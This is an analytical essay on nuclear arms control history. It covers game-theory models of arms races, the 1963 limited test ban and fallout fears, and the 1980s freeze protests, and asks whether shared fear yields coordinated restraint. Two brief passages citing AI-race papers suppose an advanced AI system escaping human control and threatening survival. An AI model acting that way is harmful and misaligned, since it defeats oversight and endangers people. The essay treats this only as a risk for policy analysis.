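# Nuclear arms control after the Cold War, and whether fear produces coordinated restraint on dangerous technologies

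## How fear could lead rivals to hold back, and how to tell whether it did

Arms control is any agreement or reciprocal practice that limits the number, type, testing or use of weapons. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 written agreements since 1713, including demilitarised zones and limits that victors imposed on the defeated. Such agreements are only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. The best-known ones date from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the open air in 1963, restricted missile defences in 1972, and agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States and Russia cut their arsenals far more deeply, and during the 1990s the established nuclear powers stopped test explosions. The last treaty limits on the two largest arsenals ended in 2026.

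Throughout those decades, many people, including some presidents and generals, feared nuclear war. Historians and political scientists still disagree about whether that fear produced the restraint. The answer matters for other feared technologies, most recently artificial intelligence, where advocates of a pause hope that rivals who share a fear will stop together.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the most widely used definition of arms control in 1961. In a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they wrote that potential enemies have a common interest in avoiding a war that neither seeks and in limiting the cost and risk of their military competition. That common interest makes coordinated restraint possible, in which two or more rivals hold back from something each could do because each expects the others to hold back too. A treaty is one way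 to coordinate. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article on arms races that did not end in war, also examines unilateral action and tacit bargaining, in which each side responds to the other's moves without a signed agreement. Either can lead to a moratorium, which is a declared halt that no treaty makes binding. Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, using methods such as inspections, satellites and seismometers. Stigma is the social and diplomatic disapproval a government faces for having or using a widely condemned weapon, whether or not it has signed anything. A government that scraps a weapon it has no use for, whatever its rivals do, is not practicing coordinated restraint, though the result can look the same from outside.

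Public fear is widespread worry about a technology, visible in polls, protests, votes or boycotts. Elite fear is worry among leaders, officials or scientists, whether or not the public shares it. The two are hard to separate in practice. The sociologist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, finds that mass movements against nuclear weapons have generally grown when experts disagreed and the losing side sought public support. Veterans of the wartime bomb project were appealing to the public before the end of 1945. The distinction matters more when comparing countries. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, points out that disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships (NIPP 2025). Bone, in *Peace Through Protest?*, notes that Soviet leaders were largely, though not wholly, insulated from public opinion when they made nuclear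 policy. Any fear that influenced both superpowers at once was therefore probably mostly elite fear, at least in Moscow.

### The arms race as a game

Suppose two states can each build a new weapon, and each must decide without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both build, each gets 2, because both have spent the money and neither is safer from the other. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

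| A state's own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build, with no danger to itself | 4 | 2 |
| Build, and lose 1.5 through the danger | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, a state does better by building whether it expects its rival to hold back (4 against 3) or to build (2 against 0). So both build and end with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, trust does not help, because a state that trusts its rival to hold back still does better by building.

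Restraint can hold if the states face the same choice every year and both care enough about the future. Suppose each responds to any building by the other by building every year afterward. A state that cheats then gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. Neither state has to fear the weapon itself, only the other's response, which is a first reason not to attribute every agreement to fear of the weapon.

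A state may also fear the weapon it builds, which might cause an accident, poison its own population or draw an attack. The table's last row accounts for this fear by deducting 1.5 from the payoff of any state that builds. Against a rival that holds back, a state now gets 2.5 from building and 3 from holding back, so mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by breaking it alone. Against a rival that builds, a state still does better by building, 0.5 against 0, so the arms race is stable too. Which outcome the two states reach depends on trust. If a state puts the chance that its rival will hold back at *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and building is worth 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one half, so holding back is the better choice only for a state that thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

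The size of the danger also matters. If the deduction is below 1, each side does better to build, whatever its rival does. If it is above 2, each side does better to hold back regardless, so they don't need a treaty. Between 1 and 2, the choice depends on how much each side trusts the other to hold back, and the trust required for restraint falls as the danger grows.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, set out this second game through Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, in which the hunters will all eat well if they stay at their posts, but each may run after a rabbit if he suspects that the others will. He argued that fear so often works against restraint because states arm above all from fear of being exploited, which means holding back when the other side does not. In the game, this outcome has a payoff of 0. If the payoff falls to −2, because the state now believes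 that a rival with the weapon would conquer it, and the deduction stays at 1.5, the state must be more than five-sixths sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Jervis's example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which both camps were afraid. Opponents of a crash programme thought that the country could withstand the Soviet Union getting ahead for a time, while supporters thought that if it did, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

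In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) give an example involving artificial intelligence. A government thinks that a system far beyond human ability would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control and threatening human survival. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one if it abstains, and it considers domination by the rival no better than extinction. So it builds the system despite knowing the danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that both sides would still prefer not to build if each could be confident that the other would not, which makes the race a problem of trust.

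Restraint is less likely in two variations of the game. In the first, only one side is afraid. If one state loses 1.5 by building and the other loses nothing, the second will always build, and the first, seeing this, will build as well. A frightened public in one country therefore cannot produce coordinated restraint unless the other country's government also has a reason to hold back. Meyer notes that the American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s allowed for this by asking for limits on American weapons only if similar limits applied to Soviet ones.

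In the other variation, the danger spreads. One state's weapon reduces each state's payoff by 1.5, and a second builder adds no further harm. A state that holds back alone no longer escapes the danger, so it has less reason to hold back when it doubts its rival, and the trust it needs to hold back rises from one half to four-fifths. A danger that everyone shares can therefore be a weaker basis for cooperation than a danger that each builder brings on itself.

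Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar division in a fuller model of two states choosing between racing and pausing. A mutual pause is stable when the perceived harm from losing control of the technology is high enough. If the states are close to level and each fears the other's lead more than the catastrophe, a race is the only stable outcome. The model depends on the harm that leaders perceive. The evidence that this perception is rising comes from polls, expert statements and government actions, which only indirectly indicate what a leader would do in a crisis.

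Jervis's remedies follow from the numbers. Governments can make being cheated less ruinous, split one large bargain into many small ones so that each betrayal does little harm, or inspect each other. Inspection gives warning of cheating, though it cannot guarantee what a future leader will want. That warning may be enough for two states that would each hold back if the other did.

### Three explanations of nuclear restraint

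Fear could have produced restraint, but whether it did is a historical question. The historian Lawrence Wittner (2004) gives the boldest answer in *The Power of Protest*. He argues that governments saw nuclear weapons as useful additions to their power and restrained themselves only because a worldwide movement forced them to. He compares leaving the movement out of the history of nuclear restraint to leaving the civil rights movement out of the history of civil rights laws. He points to Dwight Eisenhower, who once said that nuclear weapons should be used "exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else" but later halted tests under pressure from public opinion. According to Bone, Wittner had campaigned against the bomb himself and thought the effort largely wasted until he read the government records.

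The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, an account of a seminar on Wittner's work, reports that he sees three waves of protest, in the late 1940s, around 1960 and around 1980, each followed by shifts in policy. Two commentators at the seminar accepted much of this, but not all of it. The historian David Patterson thought that most leaders were fairly pragmatic and that the movement was one of several influences on them. Stan Riveles, a retired American negotiator, said that officials responded to the movement daily but also tried to shape public opinion, and he did not recognise Wittner's picture of them as beleaguered. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, takes a position in between, which seems to fit the evidence better than either extreme. Drawing on case studies and a statistical test, he concludes that protest could put arms control on a government's agenda,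 and sometimes push a particular proposal to the top of it, but had little influence on the details once serious talks began.

A second view is that states limited weapons that no longer served them, or that served their rivals better. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The strategist Colin Gray took a more sceptical view in *House of Cards* (1992), arguing that states which badly need arms control are too hostile to get it, while states friendly enough to get it hardly need it. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, similarly describes a century of agreements that, in her reading, worked against the United States. The argument from interest is hard to disprove because almost any agreement can be said to serve a government's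 interest, even a treaty that a president signs to calm voters. The argument is informative only where records show that a government had lost its use for a weapon before anyone pressed it to give the weapon up.

A third explanation is that states refuse limits because the inspections needed to catch secret cheating could also expose them to attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an inspector who can see whether a base holds forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack the base. A deal lasts only if the reward for keeping it, weighted by the chance of catching a cheat, exceeds what a state could gain by arming in secret. More inspection raises the chance of catching cheats, but it may expose the inspected side so badly that it prefers no deal. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars for this reason, and the most successful limits of that period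 covered large warships, which spies could count. The paper finds that most Cold War agreements also covered arms that each superpower could watch from outside.

This accounts well for which weapons states managed to limit, but less well for why leaders wanted limits or why agreements end. New START, for example, expired in 2026 even though the satellites used to monitor it still worked. Vaynman has since added an explanation of timing, in which political upheaval in a rival state leads leaders to doubt their old assumptions about it, so a closely monitored deal becomes worth the risk.

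### Judging what moved a government

Leaders seldom admit that protesters changed their minds, least of all about national security. They prefer to present a new policy as their own achievement, reached despite the protests. Meyer concludes that interviews and memoirs give little evidence of whether a movement had influence, and that researchers have to infer it. They should track military doctrine, weapons programmes, spending, negotiations and official language over many years, and look for changes that are hard to explain without the movement.

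Even then the inference is difficult. Causation can run both ways, since a military build-up provokes protest, which may then slow the build-up. A weapon that a government never built leaves little evidence. Movements also ask for far more than they get, so their own members tend to count partial success as failure. The effects may also come late. The freeze campaign faded while new American missiles were arriving in Europe, and the large fall in warhead numbers came years later. Meyer is right that studying a short period would miss such effects. But over a long enough period, almost any movement could claim almost any result, so his method needs other checks.

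Timing is the simplest of these tests. If fear caused restraint, fear should have risen before the decision to hold back, and restraint should have weakened when fear subsided, unless a treaty or habit sustained it. Wittner's waves of protest fit the first prediction. But protest tends to peak at the same time as weapons programmes and international tension, which can frighten leaders even without protest.

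Documents that record leaders' reasons are better evidence, and private ones written at the time are the best. In March 1958 Eisenhower remarked in private that the new nuclear weapons were tremendously powerful, but less powerful than world opinion in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. Bone quotes the remark from Wittner's book. Because Eisenhower had no audience to flatter, his remark is much stronger evidence than the American ambassador Madeleine Albright's public statement, at a United Nations ceremony in 1996, that ordinary people everywhere had sought the test ban treaty. If Meyer is right about how leaders treat protest, the absence of such remarks from the files also proves little.

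Fear is also a more likely cause if governments limited what people feared. The 1963 treaty banned the tests that spread radioactive fallout but allowed underground testing. That fits public fear of fallout better than fear of nuclear war. When few people worried about what was limited, the more likely cause is that the limit served governments' interests or that compliance was easy to check.

The last test is to look for cases where fear was high but no restraint followed, because a list of treaties alone would make fear look more effective than it was. In the late 1940s, for example, the first wave of alarm about the bomb faded as the Cold War deepened. By Meyer's account, fear of the Soviet Union came to exceed fear of nuclear war in the West. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, an author's summary of their 2026 article on the history of the bomb, adds that people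 at the time did not agree that the weapon threatened humanity's existence. The late political scientist Nathan Sears studied a longer run of such failures in a dissertation whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He found that when states faced a threat to all of humanity, the most important factor was whether the great powers agreed with one another or were rivals.

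## Radioactive fallout and the 1963 ban on tests in the open air

A nuclear explosion splits heavy atoms into lighter ones, many of them radioactive. The radioactive debris that comes back down is called fallout. If the fireball touches the ground, it also draws up soil or coral, which mixes with the radioactive atoms and condenses into dust. The heavier grains fall downwind of the test within about a day. The finest rise with the cloud. A hydrogen bomb can be up to a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and can carry these fine grains into the stratosphere, where they drift round the world for months or years before coming down with the rain.

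Strontium-90 alarmed scientists more than any other substance in fallout. It behaves in the body much like calcium and takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* describes how it reached children in St. Louis, a city downwind of the Nevada test site. Rain washed it onto pasture, cows ate the grass, and children who drank the milk absorbed the strontium into their growing bones and teeth. There it irradiates bone and marrow, which can cause bone cancer and leukaemia. Although each child's dose was small, hundreds of millions of children were exposed.

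### How fallout became a public fear

Fallout became world news on 1 March 1954, when the United States set off a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion equalled 15 million tons of TNT, far more than its designers expected. A declassified military analysis from that May, published in Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), found that a bomb of this size contaminated about 5,000 square miles at levels dangerous to human life. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of the crew died within months. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and the Pope warned of fallout at Easter. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, although its own studies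 had raised doubts about strontium-90 in food.

In 1957 Linus Pauling, an American chemist and Nobel laureate, predicted that the tests already held would cause a million early deaths and leave 200,000 children with serious mental or physical defects, Wittner recounts in an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus. In January 1958, Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Scientists still debate how much harm the low doses of radiation from fallout do. A 2001 study by two American health agencies, cited by Burr and Montford, tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

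Protest groups turned these estimates into appeals to parents. In 1958 the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) bought a full page of the New York Times to call for a delay to that summer's tests. According to Time's *THE ATOM*, SANE warned of thousands of malformed babies and urged readers to write to the president. On 1 November 1961, two months after the Soviet Union resumed testing, a new group called Women Strike for Peace held marches in about 60 American cities, with a total turnout of 50,000 by the organisers' count. Many marchers presented themselves as mothers protecting their children's milk.

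The St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey gave parents a measurable sign of fallout in their children. Local scientists, doctors, dentists and other residents began collecting baby teeth, which children shed anyway, at the end of the 1950s. The crown of a tooth takes up strontium mainly while it is forming, so its strontium content reflects exposure during a known period. Rosenthal, one of the survey's scientists, later explained how to interpret the measurements. A baby incisor forms 32 per cent of its crown before birth, and a second molar only 5 per cent. The strontium level in a tooth is therefore an average of the levels before and after birth, weighted by the share of the crown formed in each period. An incisor partly reflects the mother's diet during pregnancy, while a second molar reflects almost entirely the child's own diet.

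Washington University in St. Louis, whose dental school tested the teeth, says the project's first federal grant was $197,454 and that volunteers left forms in schools, libraries and drugstores. The laboratory shielded its radiation counter with steel from a First World War battleship, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. Estimates of the number of teeth collected range from more than 250,000 (*Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy*, The Appendix, 2014) to more than 300,000 (*Baby teeth from the '50s still helping medicine*, St. Louis Beacon, 2008). In the best-known result, reported in *Incisors in the heartland* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

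Both The Appendix and the St. Louis Beacon credit the survey with persuading President John F. Kennedy to sign the test ban. The dates make this doubtful, at least for the famous result about children born in 1963. Children begin to lose their baby teeth at about six, so nobody could have measured those teeth until the end of the decade. When Kennedy signed, the survey could cover only children born before about 1958. However, Eric Reiss, a Washington University physician, presented results to the Senate in support of the treaty, which may have helped ratification.

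Opinion surveys give some indication of how far the alarm spread beyond activists. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) compared more than 500 American surveys with government decisions on four arms control initiatives, including the test ban. In April 1954, a month after Castle Bravo, 71 per cent of Americans wanted to go ahead with hydrogen bomb tests. By 1957 a slim majority thought fallout was dangerous, but in 1961 about 61 per cent did not believe the air yet held enough radiation to be a danger. Only 10 to 20 per cent gave fallout as their reason for wanting to stop testing or sign a ban.

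Most Americans wanted to stop nuclear tests only if the Soviet Union did too. Across all the surveys from 1946 to 1963, an average of 60 per cent wanted tests to continue, yet an average of 67 per cent supported an agreement with the Soviet Union to stop them. Graham shows that these answers were consistent. In surveys in 1955 and 1956, 80 per cent opposed ending American hydrogen bomb tests, but most of them favoured an agreement under which all countries would stop. Adding the 15 per cent who would have stopped anyway brings support for a joint ban to about 65 per cent.

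The surveys are strong evidence that fear of fallout was not the main reason most Americans supported the ban, but they do not establish whether that fear influenced the government. A worried tenth of adults is still millions of people, enough to hold large protests and send officials a great many letters, and officials often mistook the views of the politically active for those of everyone else. The surveys also covered only Americans, while the officials who argued for a halt worried most about foreign opinion.

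### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The first attempt to win votes with a test ban went badly. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, proposed a moratorium on testing and made it a staple of his campaign that October. Steiner, in *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election*, finds that Stevenson had not at first meant it to be a major issue. Eisenhower attacked the proposal as a one-sided concession and won 41 states. Graham blames Stevenson's presentation, which never made clear that the Soviet Union would have to stop testing too.

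Eisenhower then moved towards halting tests himself. He had complained to his National Security Council in May 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and had seen a moratorium as a way to put the Soviet Union on the spot. In the spring of 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that continued testing could lose the United States allies such as Japan, West Germany and Britain, and asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". These remarks, from internal records that Burr and Montford collected, show that both men feared the political damage from testing more than the fallout.

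Knopf reaches a similar view of how protest worked in this case. Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own schemes, such as sharing peaceful nuclear technology, and was not naturally inclined to halt testing. Protest at home and abroad convinced his administration that any talks would have to put testing first. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998), a wider statistical analysis, found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War, but it does not cover Moscow's reasons for wanting them.

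Graham disputes the role of fallout, noting that Eisenhower reaffirmed his opposition to a ban in June 1954, at the height of the outcry over Castle Bravo, and did not change course for about three years. That delay counts against a simple account in which alarm produced a treaty. But it also weakens Graham's preferred explanation, domestic support for a joint ban, because that support was already strong in 1955. Other things had changed by 1958. The United States had shown that it could test underground, so it would lose less by giving up tests in the air. Lewis Strauss, a fierce opponent of a ban, left the Atomic Energy Commission that summer. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told the president that by the end of the year the country would be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of weapon, a lead that a halt would have preserved.

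The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was stopping its tests. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that about 170 listening posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, or a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain hurried through a last round of tests that autumn and then stopped.

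The halt in testing lasted almost three years, although no inspectors verified it. In December 1959, Eisenhower formally ended the American commitment but promised not to resume testing without notice. The halt continued even after the Paris summit collapsed in May 1960, following the Soviet Union's downing of an American U-2 spy plane. Weapons laboratories and generals on both sides pressed for new tests, and opponents of the halt in Washington argued that the Soviet Union could be cheating underground.

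The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and held about 50 tests in the atmosphere in 60 days. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who had calculated how many people fallout would kill, had urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to resume. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of colleagues. Kennedy restarted underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following spring. In a Minnesota poll taken in September 1961, 89 per cent supported the American resumption. The share of Americans with detailed knowledge of fallout rose from 17 per cent in 1955 to 56 per cent in November 1961. People still feared fallout, but that fear no longer restrained testing once the Soviet Union had resumed.

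### Three inspections or seven

A nuclear explosion in the air scatters debris that aircraft can collect outside the testing country. A well-contained underground explosion sends out little except seismic waves, which can look like those from an earthquake. American officials therefore wanted the right to send teams to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. For several years they asked for about 20 visits a year, enough to cover a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory.

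A technical mistake had strengthened the case for more inspection visits. After underground tests in late 1958, the American air force unit that tracked foreign explosions reported that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than the Geneva experts had thought, which meant many more tremors could be mistaken for tests. The Soviet delegates disputed the new data and refused to discuss them. Burr and Montford report that the unit's figures were much too high, but its work was so secret that nobody found the error for years.

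In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the end of the Cuban missile crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests, and offered two or three inspections a year. He believed Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had indicated that two to four would be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten. Khrushchev answered in January that he thought inspection unnecessary and had agreed to it only to get a treaty.

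By April the gap was three inspections against seven. In a joint letter, which appears in U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, called it "real and substantial" but solvable. They suggested a pool of inspections to use over several years. A contemporary newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the pool at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Privately, Kennedy was prepared to accept six a year, or even five.

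*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that three and seven inspections were both political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not figures derived from seismology. That seems right, but a compromise on five would probably not have saved the full ban. The two sides had not agreed who would choose the sites or how inspectors would work. Khrushchev had another reason to resist, later writing that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is close to the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspection exposes the inspected side. In Washington, a private count of senators found a full ban ten votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

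Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. John McCone, who succeeded Strauss at the Atomic Energy Commission, had proposed this in early 1959, and the United States offered versions of it in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev refused each time and held out for a full ban until the late spring of 1963. By then Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, had been carrying messages between him and Kennedy for months. Cousins also helped write the June speech in which Kennedy called for easing the Cold War. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt. After a short negotiation in Moscow, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as underground explosions whose debris crossed a border.

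### What moved the governments

The treaty drew its line where it did because outsiders could detect open-air tests. This explanation is hard to separate from fear of fallout, because the debris that foreign aircraft detected also contaminated milk in other countries. A ban on the tests people feared would have covered almost the same tests as a ban on those governments could check. The history of the talks helps separate the two explanations. Both sides first sought a ban on all tests, and the limited ban entered the negotiations as a way around their dispute over inspections. But while detection made a ban practical, it didn't give anyone a reason to want one. American aircraft had picked up traces of the first Soviet bomb in 1949, 14 years before the treaty.

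The Cuban missile crisis gave the leaders a reason to agree to a test ban. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that public opinion alone probably would not have produced the treaty, and credits the shock of the crisis and Khrushchev's need to relieve the Soviet economy of the arms race. Khrushchev's letter in December supports the link between the crisis and the treaty. Graham finds little sign that the crisis changed what Americans thought about a test ban, so it acted mainly through leaders' fear. The terms came earlier, in a draft close to the final treaty that the United States proposed two months before the crisis. Khrushchev kept refusing a limited ban for months after the crisis.

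Kennedy also wanted to slow the spread of the bomb. He told reporters in March 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he called this "the greatest possible danger and hazard". China worried him most, and he told his envoy in Moscow to explore joint action against its nuclear programme. Khrushchev did not respond. Soviet leaders were more afraid of a West German bomb, and American analysts had guessed as early as 1958 that the Soviets saw a test ban as a way to hold back new nuclear powers while giving up little themselves. These fears explain why both governments wanted some kind of ban. They explain less well why the two signed one that still let new nuclear powers develop weapons underground. Some of Kennedy's advisers recognised this limit and thought the treaty "worth a try" anyway.

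Fear of fallout gave a test ban part of its diplomatic value. Averell Harriman, who negotiated for Kennedy, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the only country refusing to cooperate on a "highly emotional subject". That plan depended on people around the world caring about tests. The most likely explanation is that public fear, mostly outside the United States, made testing the first thing the governments discussed, and that leaders' own fears of war and of new nuclear powers kept them negotiating after the moratorium failed. The dispute over inspections probably determined which tests they gave up.

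American opinion mattered more once the treaty was ready. Graham found that Kennedy had already decided to seek a limited ban when he learned how many voters supported a joint one. Polls that summer showed large majorities in favour of the treaty, so senators who had opposed Kennedy on other military questions saw little to gain from fighting it. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Graham thinks better polling might have led Kennedy to try for a full ban, and some of Kennedy's advisers recalled that he regretted not trying. But polls could not have persuaded Khrushchev to admit more inspectors.

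### Testing after the treaty

The treaty did not reduce the number of American or Soviet tests below the level of the early 1950s. Standard tallies, which differ slightly in how they count small explosions, give these yearly totals for all tests.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
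| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 |
| 1966 | 48 | 18 |

Testing peaked in 1958 and 1962 because countries rushed to test before the moratorium and raced to test after it, so averages over longer periods give a fairer comparison. The United States averaged about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and about 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. The Soviet average rose from about 10 to about 16.

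Fallout, by contrast, declined steeply. The United Nations estimates that the average person's yearly dose from it peaked in 1963, at about 5% of the dose from natural sources, and has since dropped by more than 90%. The superpowers and Britain never tested in the air again. France and China refused to sign the treaty and kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but on a much smaller scale than the superpowers had. Some underground tests leaked radioactive material. Graham counts many violations of the treaty. Critics of arms control did not make an issue of them because the treaty was so popular.

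Critics have long argued that this success was also a failure, because the treaty removed the harm that people could see and let the arms race continue out of sight. Wittner, who gives the protest movement most of the credit for the treaty, concedes that pressure to stop testing declined once fallout was no longer a major worry. Meyer finds that other protest movements also subside when governments appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it. *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of American attitudes to nuclear weapons from 1963 to 1980, takes its title from the decline in protest. Graham calls much of the same period the "quiet nuclear age", but notes that the war in Vietnam soon took up nearly all of the public's attention to foreign affairs. The treaty was therefore probably one of several causes of the quiet.

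The terms of ratification support the objection more directly. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, Kennedy promised to expand underground testing and to maintain the means to resume testing in the air at short notice.

Holding out for a ban on all nuclear tests would probably not have produced one. The movement against testing was strongest between 1958 and 1963, and in those years neither the Soviet government nor the US Senate would accept the terms of a full ban. Without the limited treaty, there would most likely have been more years like 1962, when both superpowers tested in the air and fallout spread around the world. The main nuclear powers did not stop testing underground for another three decades.

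## The protests of the 1980s and the treaty that removed a class of missiles

Protest against nuclear weapons stayed weak for more than a decade after the 1963 test ban. It revived in the late 1970s and soon grew larger than ever, and this time people feared nuclear war more than fallout from tests. Millions marched in the early 1980s but failed to stop a new generation of missiles. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy those missiles and many others, and historians still argue over how much the marchers contributed to the agreement.

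### New missiles and talk of surviving a nuclear war

In the second half of the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile, three-warhead missile that could hit any target in Western Europe but not reach the American mainland. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, cite a former Soviet official who said that a handful of men made the decision without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories.

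*The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) explains why the new Soviet SS-20 missile unsettled NATO. The alliance planned to answer any attack with force on a similar scale, but it had nothing in Europe to match the SS-20. An American president could respond to an SS-20 strike only with long-range weapons, and the Soviet Union might then destroy American cities. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, worried that this left Europe exposed. In December 1979 NATO offered to negotiate and threatened to deploy 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe if the talks failed.

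The Pershing II frightened Soviet leaders in turn. NATO estimated that the missile would take 15 to 20 minutes to reach its targets, while the Soviet government and Western peace groups estimated five to eight. On either estimate, leaders in Moscow would have had almost no time to decide whether a warning was real.

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 and began a large military build-up. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told Congress that American nuclear forces should be able to "prevail" in a conflict. Another defence official, Thomas K. Jones, said that people could survive in ditches covered with doors and earth, and that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it". *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) treats such remarks as attempts to calm the public, but they did not work. In a poll from late 1981, three-quarters of Americans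 expected a nuclear war within a few years.

In the autumn of 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and several other scientists warned that even a small nuclear war might bring on a "nuclear winter" that could end the human species. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block out sunlight and cool the earth. If they were right, shelters dug in the ground would be useless, and a country that struck first could ruin itself even if nobody fired back. The theory gave people a further reason for alarm, but it came too late to explain the rise of the protests, which had already drawn enormous crowds.

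### The freeze campaign and the marches in Europe

The American movement united behind a proposal by the defence analyst Randall Forsberg for a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 nearly a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, according to *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Wittner, 2013); Overpeck says only that hundreds of thousands marched. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine.

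West Europeans marched mainly against the missiles that NATO planned to station in their countries, although some campaigns also demanded the removal of the SS-20s. British disarmament groups, Dutch and West German churches and the new West German Green Party grew quickly. Wittner estimates that five million people demonstrated around the world in the autumn of 1983. Independent peace groups also appeared in East Germany, Hungary and the Soviet Union, where the authorities harassed and jailed their members.

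American support for the freeze was broad but conditional. Polls found 70 to 80 per cent in favour, but about as many people doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to such a treaty. Americans had attached much the same condition to a test ban in the 1950s. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution for a negotiated freeze by 278 votes to 149. The resolution was not binding, the Senate did not pass it, and later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. The Democrats supported the freeze in their platform for the 1984 election, in which Reagan won 49 of the 50 states.

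The movement had some influence on spending. Congress eventually paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration had wanted. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that getting even that money took political support, which required an arms control policy "worthy of the name".

### What "The Day After" changed

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the survivors in the nearby town of Lawrence. The film-makers did without the Defense Department's help because it had insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million. Freeze groups had obtained copies in advance and organised viewing parties, hoping to gain many recruits. Conservatives expected hysteria, and counsellors set up telephone lines for distressed viewers,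 but these received few calls.

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports telephone surveys of random national samples, conducted before and after the film on the evening of its broadcast. Views on weapons and nuclear war hardly changed. The only surprise was that support for Reagan rose, much as support for presidents often does in a crisis. The researchers also examined messages to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a surge in activism.

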